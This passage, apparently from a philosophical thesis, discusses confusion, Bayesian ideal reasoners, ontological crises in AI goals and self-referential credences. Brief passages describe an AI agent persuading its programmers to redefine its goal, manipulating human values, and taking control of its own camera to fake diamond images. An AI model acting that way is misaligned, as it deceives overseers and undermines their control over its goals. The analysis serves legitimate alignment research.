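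One reader objected that a single number leaves out what matters. If a shop described as "500 metres away" is really 480 metres away, the useful figure is the error of 20 metres, not a degree of truth. In the fridge example, the useful information is which meaning of "water" the person had in mind. This objection seems right, and Ngo himself says he can't yet define what it means for a claim to be true to one degree rather than another.

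Ngo also proposes reasoning with whole models instead of separate statements. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and "every point on a sphere's surface is equally far from its centre" is exactly true. Together they imply that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which would mean there are no mountains. Valid logic can therefore lead from a mostly true premise to an absurd conclusion. For this reason, Ngo prefers to say that the spherical model as a whole is close to the truth, and that it is useful for astronomy but not for choosing a ski resort.

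He concludes that Bayesian reasoning is a special case that applies only when exactly one of the available hypotheses is exactly true. This criticism is fair against someone who assigns credence to English sentences. It has less force against the universal mixture, whose hypotheses are already models. The limit on the mixture's log loss holds whether or not any of them is true, so a program that models the Earth as perfectly round can gain weight by forecasting eclipses well and lose weight by forecasting mountain views badly.

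### Dropping the word and keeping the facts

In both the shop and the fridge, the trouble disappears when somebody replaces the loose description with a more exact one. A defender of the ideal reasoner can argue that it does the same with "bald", dropping the word and keeping the number and arrangement of the hairs. The reasoner may also predict that 40 per cent of people would call this man bald, but that is a fact about speakers. Once it knows the facts about his head and about English, it has no question left to answer.

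The more exact words may be vague too. Field mentions that it is indeterminate exactly which atoms belong to a person's body, and the same goes for a hair. He thinks it arguable that no sentence is entirely free of such worries. But the universal mixture doesn't need perfectly exact words, because its hypotheses assign probabilities to sequences of 0s and 1s. In a real machine, the voltage that represents a digit may be borderline, but the circuit turns it into a 0 or a 1 before the reasoner receives it.

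Dropping the word "bald" works well for beliefs, but a reasoner whose *goal* mentions bald people can't simply drop it. Dropping a word also works only if the reasoner's other concepts can express the facts, and people often use a word for centuries without suspecting that it needs replacing.

For example, before Newton, people who called one object "heavier than" another didn't distinguish mass, the amount of matter in an object, from weight, the force with which gravity pulls on it. On the Earth's surface the two are almost perfectly proportional. But a 12-kilogram rock on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram rock on Earth and weighs less than half as much. In Field's view there is no fact about whether the Moon rock was "heavier" in the old sense, because the old word "sort of stood for" both relations. Later, Einstein in effect discovered that "mass" covered two further quantities.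 People who said "heavier" were treating two things as one, but they weren't careless, and logic alone would not have shown them the problem.

### One name for two ants

Camp's book *Confusion* examines this kind of mistake through a simpler story, retold in *A new kind of semantics for confusion* (2011). Fred buys an ant colony, and the seller tells him it contains one big ant and many small ones. In fact there are two big ants, A and B. Fred names "the big ant" Charley, then makes many claims about Charley and draws conclusions from them.

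Fred falsely believes that there is only one big ant. But a friend who had read the seller's leaflet and never looked at the colony would share that belief without having mixed up any ants. The belief that A is B is a better candidate for Fred's confusion, but he cannot think about A separately from B, so it is hard to see how he could believe that they are identical. Camp denies that confusion is this sort of mental state. On his view, someone who calls Fred confused is taking a position on how to judge Fred's reasoning.

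Suppose Fred sees A asleep and says "Charley is asleep", then sees B's bent leg and says "Charley has a bent leg". He concludes that some ant is asleep and has a bent leg. If "Charley" meant A in one premise and B in the other, Fred has equivocated, meaning he has used one word in two senses within an argument. Camp thinks this verdict is unfair because Fred is reasoning exactly as a logical person should. To avoid it, Camp refuses to call any of Fred's claims about Charley true or false, even "Charley is an ant".

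Camp still needs a test for good reasoning that doesn't depend on truth. MacFarlane's *The Logic of Confusion* explains the test Camp proposes. Two imaginary experts, Sam and Sal, each judge Fred's simple statements. Sam takes "Charley" to mean A, and Sal takes it to mean B. A statement can get a yes, a no, both or neither. An argument is valid if its conclusion has a yes whenever all the premises do, and has a no only if at least one premise does.

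The test rejects some arguments that are valid in ordinary logic. Suppose A is asleep, B is awake, and neither has wings. Sam says yes to "Charley is asleep or has wings", Sal says yes to "Charley is not asleep", and nobody says yes to "Charley has wings". Fred therefore may not infer the third sentence from the first two. MacFarlane suggests judging each argument from one expert's perspective at a time instead, which preserves all of ordinary logic. Here the second premise is false from Sam's perspective and the first is false from Sal's, so the argument doesn't lead from truths to a falsehood from either perspective.

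MacFarlane also disagrees with Camp about what confusion is. He thinks calling someone confused is like calling them dyslexic, in that it describes how their mind works rather than attributing a false belief to them. Fred keeps information about two ants in a single mental file. This isn't carelessness, since he has no second file to use. On this account, the mistake happens before he starts reasoning, so better logic would not correct it.

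### One city with two names

A perfectly logical thinker can also make the opposite mistake, taking one thing for two. In Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), a Frenchman called Pierre hears wonderful things about a distant city and says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). Later he moves to a shabby part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating between the languages. He says in English that London is not pretty, but he stands by what he said in French because he assumes that London and Londres are different cities.

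If we report Pierre's beliefs in the usual way, he believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. But Pierre may be a leading logician who would never tolerate a contradiction, and no amount of reflection would show him that he had made a mistake. In Kripke's words, he "lacks information, not logical acumen".

Kripke shows this with a variant. In France, Pierre comes to believe that if New York is pretty, so is London. In England, he comes to believe that London isn't pretty. It appears to follow that New York isn't pretty, but Pierre can't draw that conclusion, because as far as he knows, his two beliefs are about different cities and combining them would be a fallacy.

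Pierre also can't find the mistake by comparing descriptions. He may have learned in French that "Londres" is the capital of "Angleterre", and in English that London is the capital of England, but he can avoid contradiction by supposing that these are two countries. The same problem can arise within one language. Someone may hear of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the Polish statesman and not realize that they were the same man, supposing instead that two people shared the name.

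Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, describes a world in which Pierre would be right about everything. In that world, Bristol has become beautiful and been renamed in honour of Sir Ogdred Londer, so the French call it "Londres". London has decayed into slums, and the French have little reason to mention it and never do so in front of Pierre. Pierre has the same experiences there as in our world. If someone told him that he lived there, he would be surprised only by how often he had been right. Lewis concludes that Pierre's beliefs are consistent, and that the standard account of what sentences like "Pierre believes that London is pretty" report must be wrong.

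Kripke accepts that one can state all the facts about what Pierre says and which city causes him to say it, but insists that this leaves open whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. The question may be ill-defined, if "believes" is as vague here as "bald" is for some heads. In any case, it is about how to describe Pierre. He can wrongly think that London and Londres are two cities without being muddled about either.

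### Moved without noticing

Pierre knows two names, so he could wonder whether they belong to the same city. In *The transparency of mental content revisited*, Boghossian (2010) returns to an argument he had developed since 1992, about someone who knows only one name and has no reason to wonder. The argument uses Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where a different liquid, "twater", looks and behaves just like water. Many philosophers accept externalism, the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. If they are right, "water" on Twin Earth refers to twater.

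Peter, who grew up on Earth, is moved to Twin Earth in his sleep and never finds out. After enough time there, his everyday thoughts about "water" are about twater, the different liquid found there, though his memories of Earth are still about water. Looking at a lake, he remembers one from his childhood. He thinks that there was water in that lake and there is water in this one, so both lakes have contained the same liquid. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because "water" means water in the first premise and twater in the second. Peter has equivocated, and he can't detect this by examining his own thoughts.

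Boghossian, in *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, points out that we can't accept all of the following: that Peter is rational, that rational people can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone, and that Peter can't. He regards this as a problem for externalism, which blurs the line between lacking information and mishandling it. Philosophers have tried several ways out:

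- Michael Tye held that Peter's old concept disappears when he acquires the new one, so he has only one meaning to use. In a similar case about the singer Luciano Pavarotti, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a reading on which the argument is valid but starts from a false memory.
- Tyler Burge thought that memory keeps the meaning fixed throughout a piece of reasoning. Critics reply that the meaning would then depend on which premise Peter thought of first.
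- Roy Sorensen and Paulo Faria hold that being rational is partly a matter of luck, and that Peter is unlucky.
- De Sá Pereira accepts that Peter is blind to the reasoning he is performing, and concludes that only logical and formal abilities are "in the head".

Robert Stalnaker's solution is closer to a Bayesian one. He imagines a man who sees the bow of one ship and the stern of another, and takes them for parts of the same ship. One ship is an aircraft carrier and the other is British, so the man concludes that there is a British aircraft carrier in the harbour. Stalnaker treats him as reasoning validly from an unspoken false assumption, that this ship is that one. Boghossian doubts that this account works for Peter. Peter has only one word for the two liquids, so anyone explaining the difference in his terms would have to say "This stuff is water and not water", which sounds like a contradiction.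 Peter may be unable even to consider the false assumption, so it is odd to say that he makes it.

This can also happen on Earth. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) mentions the word "billion", which traditionally meant a million million in Britain and a thousand million in America. Someone who moves between the two communities without noticing the difference might remember that a debt was "20 billion", read that it is now "25 billion", and conclude that it has grown. If the old figure used the British meaning and the new one the American, the debt has shrunk to 1/800 of its former size.

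### Separate hypotheses for one ant and two

The Bayesian reply is that none of these people has treated one big ant and two big ants as separate possibilities. An ideal reasoner with a universal prior would have hypotheses of both kinds and give each hypothesis its own credence. It would never have to put observations of A and B into one file, because each hypothesis specifies which observations come from the same ant.

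For example, suppose the reasoner trusts the seller and starts with a credence of 0.99 that there is one big ant and 0.01 that there are two. It then looks at the colony in pairs of glances, with ten seconds between the two glances in each pair, and sees a single big ant in each glance. If there is only one big ant, it has a 5 per cent chance of crossing from one end to the other between the two glances. If there are two, one stays at each end and each glance is equally likely to catch either, so each pair of glances has a 50 per cent chance of catching ants at opposite ends.

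| Pair of glances | Probability if one ant | Probability if two ants | Credence in two ants afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | | | 0.010 |
| Same end | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Opposite ends | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Opposite ends | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| Opposite ends | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.842 |
| Opposite ends | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.982 |

Each sighting at opposite ends multiplies the odds that there are two ants by ten. If the reasoner saw two big ants at the same time, its credence that there is only one would immediately drop to zero.

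The reasoner's forecasts differ from Fred's. Suppose that in the third pair of glances, the reasoner sees an ant's gait clearly for the first time, and the ant on the left is limping. The ant it then sees on the right is standing still. Fred would take it for granted that "Charley" will limp when he moves. The reasoner has a credence of 0.653 that this is the same ant, which would limp, and 0.347 that it is another. If one ant in twenty limps, its forecast of a limp accounts for both possibilities and is 0.653 + 0.347 × 0.05, or about 0.67.

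Pierre's mistake can be treated the same way. An ideal reasoner with his experiences would give some credence to worlds with one city and some to worlds like Lewis's, and a map with both names on it would soon settle the matter. Peter's case is harder because nothing he can observe distinguishes water from twater. He would observe the same things whether or not someone had moved him, so his observations don't change the odds that he was moved. An ideal reasoner in his position would be nearly certain that the two lakes contained the same liquid. Its error would be factual, which preserves the distinction that Boghossian wants to keep.

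### Whether the evidence itself can be mixed

This reply assumes that the reasoner can describe its evidence before deciding how many ants there are. "A big ant at the opposite end" makes sense whether there is one ant or two. But Fred's notebook has entries like "Charley limped". To update on that, the reasoner needs the probability that Charley limped if there are two ants. Suppose ant A limps and ant B doesn't. Then the entry is true of one ant and false of the other, and nothing determines which is Charley, so the reasoner has no definite probability to use in Bayes' rule.

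Mistaking two things for one can have worse consequences than a missing number. Suppose the notebook contains the entry "the ant on the right is the one I saw on the left", but they were different ants. A reasoner that updates on this entry as evidence assigns zero probability to every hypothesis in which the two were different. It rules out the true hypothesis, which it had originally considered possible, and cannot recover it however well it calculates.

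One remedy is to update only on the fact that Fred *wrote* "Charley limped". The two-ant hypothesis easily explains this, since it predicts that Fred will write those words whenever he sees either ant limp. But to use the remedy, the reasoner must treat its own records as marks that need explaining, and Fred has no reason to do that.

A reasoner defined only over its input stream does this automatically. Its evidence consists of facts such as "the 4,017th digit was a 1", which imply nothing about what caused the digit or whether the same thing caused an earlier one. It therefore describes past observations without using any term that could conflate two ants. If a camera gives the same digits for both ants, the reasoner has less evidence to tell them apart, but it can keep both hypotheses.

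A change in surroundings doesn't mislead the reasoner the way it misleads Peter, either. In his *Reply to Otero's "Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed"* (2014), Boghossian notes that Peter's reasoning is valid if one identifies his thoughts narrowly, by their form and not by what they refer to. The digits of an input stream are also identified by their form. Suppose somebody swaps the cables of the reasoner's two cameras at some point in the first million digits. The reasoner never assumed that a digit would always mean the same thing, and its mixture contains programs with such a swap built in. Specifying when the swap happens takes only about 20 bits.

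A reasoner that starts from raw digits and a universal prior escapes this confusion because of its prior and the form of its evidence, neither of which depends on computing power. A Bayesian with unlimited computing power could still be as confused as Fred if it received its evidence as sentences about Charley. So limited computation is not the only source of confusion.

Programs in the mixture can still have a Charley file, but they lose weight once that file makes their forecasts wrong, just as the programs that modelled two rabbits as one did. The reasoner can forecast what each look at the colony will show, and even what Fred will write in his notebook, without deciding which ant is Charley.

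## Goals that refer to things the best model lacks

Suppose the reasoner has to keep Charley fed in the ant colony. It can no longer leave open which ant is Charley, because feeding A and feeding B are different actions. An agent with a goal about the world has to find the things its goal refers to, and even a model that predicts extremely well may not contain them.

### Equal predictions from different contents

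Demski's *The Pointers Problem* uses the example of depression. People talk about it as a hidden condition that causes a set of symptoms, but many psychologists believe there are only the symptoms, which reinforce one another. Two toy models show that both views can fit the same data. In the first, half of a group have depression. Low mood and poor sleep each occur in 90 per cent of the people with depression and 10 per cent of the people without it, and the two symptoms are independent within each half. The second model contains no depression. Half of the group have low mood, and poor sleep occurs in 82 per cent of those people and 18 per cent of the rest.

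| Symptoms | Probability in the model with depression | Probability in the model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| Low mood only | 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| Poor sleep only | 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 |

No survey of symptoms can change the odds between these models, so someone who only wants to predict the next survey's results doesn't need to choose between them. Someone who wants to reduce depression can measure success in the first model, but the second has no quantity that would measure it.

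An experiment could distinguish these two models. If a drug acted on mood alone, sleep would improve only in the second model. Other pairs of models predict the same observations whatever anyone does. For example, the universe might run on quantum physics, or a huge computer made of classical atoms might simulate quantum physics and send the results to the reasoner's camera.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation between such models must exist. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and each has a hidden variable that fully explains the correlation between the sets. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, only if she could work out its value from either set alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, because it can be determined from any part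 of the gas. No weaker condition would guarantee a translation, because Bob could use the first set of observations itself as his variable, and Alice's would then have to be a function of that set. The same argument applies to the second set.

Depression fails the test in the toy model because judging by either symptom alone gives the wrong answer for one person in ten. Diamond should come closer to passing, because its hardness and its X-ray pattern each identify it almost perfectly. Wentworth and Lorell show that their result holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met, so good models should mostly agree about typical diamonds. It remains unclear how to handle unusual cases and what an agent does when its model changes.

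### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification* sets the task of writing a program that, with unlimited computation, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose this goal because diamond seems to have an exact definition: carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But there is no general rule for finding carbon in the unlabelled programs of a universal mixture.

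Yudkowsky therefore considers a more restricted agent, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of indivisible classical atoms. Each simulated atom has a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The agent tries to maximize the number of type-6 atoms that bond with four other type-6 atoms.

None of this agent's hypotheses includes nuclei or quantum fields, so when its instruments detect their effects, the simplest hypothesis that fits is the giant computer made of classical atoms. The agent predicts its observations well by assuming they are this computer's output, and it tries to increase the number of diamonds *outside* the computer. The diamonds in front of its camera don't count toward its goal, since they contain no fundamental carbon atoms. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious how such an agent would behave.

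Its designers would want it to conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. Yudkowsky calls this step utility rebinding and knows of no formula for it. Even the natural rebinding leaves open whether carbon-14 counts, since it has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. People who defined diamond before anyone knew about neutrons never decided this, and complete knowledge of physics would not settle the question.

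Other agents would stop working. In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), Wei Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change and models the world as everyday objects. A prankster replaces its model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input. The new model supplies a list of particles instead, so the robot crashes.

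### De Blanc's translation method

Peter de Blanc introduced the term "ontological crisis" in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which proposes a method for carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation with some probability. A model therefore consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action (T) and one table of observation probabilities (A). The old and new models have the same available actions and observations.

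The old goal gives every old state a utility. To extend it, de Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if φ assigns a new state a 50% chance of being an old state with utility 1 and a 50% chance of being one with utility 0, the new state has utility 0.5.

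To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, and requires that either model can be used in place of the other. If we translate a state of the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back, we should get the result that the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the roles reversed, and a translated state should predict the same observations as the original.

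De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q), which is the average extra log loss from forecasting with Q when the outcomes follow P. Writing 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one and *x* for an action, the method picks the two maps that minimize:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Each D adds up the divergences for all the states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which does not fit the sizes of the tables. The version here follows his description in words.)

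In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them in small steps and got stuck at several different solutions. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with the utilities it gives for the agent's goal and for another goal the agent might have had.

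| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If φ matched the new fourth place with the old right end, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end at a place where it sees neither end, and the divergence would be infinite.

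The other goal, the third of four places, is harder. It is both third from the left and second from the right, and in a corridor of five those are different places. The method sends the agent to the fourth place, which is second from the right, but an agent that cared about its distance from the left end would want the third. Exploring the corridor won't reveal which description mattered.

### Choices that evidence does not supply

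De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. An ideal reasoner could find the exact minimum immediately, but somebody has to choose the quantity to minimize. De Blanc's formula, for example, gives errors about movement the same weight as errors about observations and counts every state equally, even those the agent will never visit.

Thomas Colthurst (2013) objects that the translated goal may not be what the agent "really wants". Suppose a robot believes that a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and its utility is the number of its position. It then discovers that there are a hundred, numbered 0 to 99. If each new position maps to its first digit, with single-digit positions mapping to 0, positions 50 to 59 are all worth 5, and the robot has no reason to move from one to the next. A smoother utility, such as a tenth of the position number, seems closer to the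 original aim. A reader replied that the values can rise gradually because φ gives probabilities, but this works only if the best φ happens to blur the boundaries between groups of ten.

Colthurst's remedy is a prior over utility functions, which might favour those that are smooth, symmetrical or simple. He calls these preferences "meta-preferences" and says that the designer must provide them. For example, a robot that is cautious about risking one resource may discover a new one. Nothing will make it cautious about the new resource unless it has meta-preferences or learns that one resource can replace the other. Colthurst thinks there is no predetermined right answer about whether it should be cautious.

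Whether to translate the goal at all is also a choice. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value heat for its own sake and then learn that it is the disordered motion of particles. They could go on valuing it under its new description, or decide that only fundamental heat was worth having and stop caring. Both responses are consistent, so consistency alone is no reason to prefer one. The article recommends keeping the value by default, and acknowledges that this is a claim about what one should do. The default gives less guidance if the people had also valued the "heat" of chili peppers, since they must then decide whether to value particle motion, spiciness or both.

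### Defining the goal over observations

One reply is to state goals in terms that don't depend on the agent's model. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI maximizes the rewards it receives as part of its input, so it never has to look inside a model for the things its goal refers to. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a wide class of utility functions over the full history of actions and observations.

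Such a goal always has a definite value once the history is complete. But some programs in the mixture eventually stop producing observations, and the designer must decide how to interpret this without evidence to settle the question. It could mean that the agent has died, in which case the shortened history needs a utility, or only that the program has failed to predict what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for interpreting it as death.

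The larger problem is that people usually want something other than observations. An agent that maximizes pictures of diamonds can succeed by taking control of its own camera. In an earlier essay also called *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth points out that people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or hear of. Restating that goal in terms of sensory input would turn it into a different goal.

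A defender could define the utility of each history as the expected amount of diamond in the world, given that history. This agent would gain nothing by showing itself fake pictures, because its history would include the act of faking them. But calculating the expected amount requires someone to specify how much diamond there is in every program in the mixture, so the designer has to solve the original problem before switching the agent on.

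A reader of Dai's essay suggested another way to avoid translation. The world determines what appears in a person's mental map, so a goal about the map already depends on the world. One can therefore judge any state of the world by asking what the old map would have shown. This gives a definite answer, but it also assigns value to anything the old map would have wrongly shown as valuable, such as a good imitation diamond.

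### Treating the goal's meaning as a hypothesis

A Bayesian might prefer to treat the goal's meaning as uncertain. LessWrong's *Value learning* describes a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent assigns a probability to each utility function in a pool of possible ones, given its history so far. The agent could then assign a probability of 0.5 each to "carbon-14 counts" and "carbon-14 doesn't count".

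Suppose an agent that is 50% sure carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond can make either 10 tonnes of ordinary diamond or 15 tonnes of carbon-14 diamond. The second option has an expected value of 7.5 tonnes, so the agent chooses the first. An agent that was certain of its goal but valued carbon-14 diamond at half the usual rate would make the same choice. If nothing could ever settle whether carbon-14 diamond counts, the first agent's "uncertainty" is just that preference. But if the first agent could find out before choosing, it would expect to get 15 tonnes half the time and 10 tonnes the other half, or 12.5 on average, so it should give up as much as 2.5 tonnes for the answer, while the second agent should give up nothing.

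So it matters what fact the agent is uncertain about. It might be uncertain about what its programmers meant, which it can learn about by asking them. Yudkowsky recommends asking rather than averaging over the possible meanings. But the agent must then find the programmers in its new model, and "programmer" may need translating as much as "diamond" did. Also, programmers who had never heard of neutrons had no view about carbon-14. The agent can still be uncertain about what they *would* say, but their answer might depend on what it tells them first, so somebody must specify the conditions under which they are asked.

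The agent's incentive to influence the programmers also depends on whether their answer is evidence of what they already meant or a decision about what the goal will be from then on. If it is evidence, the agent gains nothing by influencing them, because that would only make the evidence worse. If it is a decision, the agent does best by persuading them to say that carbon-14 counts, which makes 15 tonnes certain. Demski warns that agents that are uncertain about human values may have an incentive to manipulate those values.

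Another candidate is the true meaning of "diamond", apart from what anyone intended or would say. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant argued that without a true boundary between diamonds and other things, there would be no fact for a machine to get right. Another replied that assuming such a boundary means assuming that somebody has already completed our intuitions about diamonds. The boundary could also be partial, and not settle whether a diamond survives being taken apart molecule by molecule and reassembled. A partial boundary seems the most plausible, and it gives the agent nothing to be uncertain about in the cases it leaves open.

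Dewey's scheme doesn't supply the missing fact. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the designer provides a probability distribution that defines which observations can change the agent's utility function. For any history, the average of the utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, is a single number. The scheme is therefore equivalent to one fixed utility function over histories that the designer chose.

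### Whose confusion it is

On one reading, only the designers were ever confused. The agent with classical atoms pursues exactly the goal it has, while the designers assumed that "carbon atom" would go on referring to the same stuff whatever physics discovered. Yudkowsky supports this reading by looking at how an agent calculates expected utility. It compares actions by adding up probability times utility over all possible worlds. If every outcome in worlds made of quarks has the same utility, those worlds add the same amount to every action's total and don't affect the choice, provided that the agent can't affect which kind of world it is in. An agent that considers quarks impossible therefore acts just like one that has a strange goal but no defective concept, because it believes in quarks and doesn't care what happens in a world made of them.

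This reply works for any agent whose goal covers all its hypotheses. De Blanc similarly proposes that the programmer specify utilities for one model and translate them automatically to all the others before turning the agent on. A reasoner with a universal prior needs this translation before it starts, because its prior gives every computable model some weight. If the goal doesn't define a utility for the outcomes in some of those models, the agent's expected utility is undefined from the first step, before any evidence favours them. A crisis can arise later, as it does for the change-collecting robot, only if the agent adds models as it goes along.

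If an ideal reasoner's goal is incomplete, however, whether to count carbon-14 is an ill-defined question that it needs to answer in order to act. It can treat this as a choice, or ask somebody with the authority to decide. As with the choice of programming language, it would be confused only if it looked for evidence of the correct answer, and unlimited computation would not prevent that mistake.

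People can't consult a designer's intentions, because evolution had none. Dai observes that our everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and treat pain almost as a label attached to a person. Physics contains no such label, so someone who cares about pain would have to decide which patterns of particles count as pain. Dai suspects there may be no principled way to do this. A commenter thought it more likely that there are too many ways.

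Demski describes how this could trouble even someone who can predict their own response perfectly. People might explain honesty, diligence and family loyalty as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy, and then learn that there are no ghosts. They might keep these values without the explanation, drop every value that depended on ghosts, or keep only some. If they could already predict their response and trusted it, an outsider could help them by following it. But they might predict their response and still doubt that it would be a good one. More computation would help them find arguments and work out their conclusions, but they would still need a standard for judging the result, because their old one was whether it kept the ghosts happy.

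## An ideal reasoner's beliefs about its own beliefs

Someone has beliefs about their own mind when they predict how they will respond to losing their ancestors' ghosts and wonder whether to trust that response. An ideal reasoner can also have beliefs about its own mind, and most of them cause no problems. For example, it can have a credence of 0.3 in rain and be certain that its credence is 0.3.

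Some truths are harder for an ideal reasoner to believe than for anyone else. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly believe "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining", even though this is often true of people. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek calls such claims "blindspots", a term from Roy Sorensen. For a reasoner that knows its own credences, "It is raining and my credence in rain is below 1/2" is a similar claim. If its credence in rain is 0.3, its credence in the whole claim is also 0.3. If its credence in rain is 1/2 or more, its credence in the claim is 0. So its credence in the claim never reaches 1/2, even when the claim is true. This is harmless, because the reasoner only lacks evidence of rain that somebody else may have.

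### A claim that no credence fits

The problem is worse when a claim's truth depends on the reasoner's credence in it. Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) examines such a case, a claim C that is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in C is below 1/2.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) gives an everyday version, adapted from Hilary Greaves. Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss promotes only people who lack confidence, and Alice is no good at pretending. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. If her credence is 0.3, she will get it, and since she knows how her boss decides, she should be certain of this. But if she becomes certain, she won't get it, so her credence should be 0. If her credence is 0, she will get the promotion.

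In Greaves's original version, Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence. A credence of 0.5 then matches the chance, and she can keep it. The sharp cut-off removes this solution, because the credence that would fit the facts drops from 1 to 0 when Alice's credence reaches 0.5, and so never equals the one she has.

An ideal reasoner that knows its own credences runs into a contradiction, because it also knows that C is true exactly when its credence in C is below 1/2. If its credence is below 1/2, coherence requires it to be certain that C is true. If its credence is 1/2 or more, coherence requires it to be certain that C is false. Either way, the required credence contradicts the one it has. More computation can't help, because the reasoner has already drawn every conclusion, and those conclusions cause the contradiction.

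Caie concluded that a rational reasoner may have to be incoherent. He measures how far credences are from the truth with the Brier score, which counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0 and averages the squared distances, so lower is better. According to Caie, the reasoner should consider only the score that each pair of credences would get if the reasoner adopted them.

| Credence in C | Credence in not-C | Is C true? | Brier score |
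|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | No | 0.49 |

No pair does better than 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.5. The best coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, scores twice as badly.

### Campbell-Moore's reply

The thesis develops Campbell-Moore's 2015 reply to Caie by showing what else his standard would require. If a claim is true exactly when the reasoner's credence in it is *at most* 1/2, the best score comes from a credence of exactly 1/2, which makes the claim true. The reasoner is then only 50 per cent sure that its credence is at most 1/2, so giving up coherence has not given it knowledge of its own credences. The standard can even favour negative credences. If a claim is true exactly when the credence in it lies strictly between −1/4 and 1/2, the credence with the best score is −1/4.

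The advice also depends on how one measures distance from the truth. Suppose a claim is true exactly when a reasoner's credence in it is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while the credence in its negation is at least 0.2. The claim is then true if the reasoner has credence 0.5 in it and 0 in its negation, and also if the credences are 0.6 and 0.2. The first pair is closer to the truth if one adds the distances (0.5 against 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6), but the second is closer if one squares them before adding, as the Brier score does (0.25 against 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20). Minimizing the plain total is equivalent to minimizing guaranteed losses from bets, so a reasoner that follows the Brier score will sometimes accept larger betting losses than it needs to.

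Campbell-Moore agrees with Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein that credences are supposed to fit the world, and that Caie's standard is wrong to also favor credences that change the world to fit them. On their view, a reasoner should use its current credences to work out what the world is like, then ask which credences would fit that world. If its credence in C is 1/3, C is true, so the best credence is 1. If its credence is 1, C is false, so the best credence is 0. But at 0, C is true, so the best credence is 1 again. This standard never requires the reasoner to be incoherent, but the reasoner can never stop revising its credence in C.

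Betting doesn't settle the matter. At a credence of 0.3, the reasoner thinks 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if C is true. But C is true at that credence, so the reasoner loses 70 cents if it sells the ticket. At a credence of 0.6, C is false, so the reasoner gets nothing back if it buys the ticket for 60 cents. Campbell-Moore advises a reasoner in this position not to bet at its own credences.

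### What a reasoner could give up

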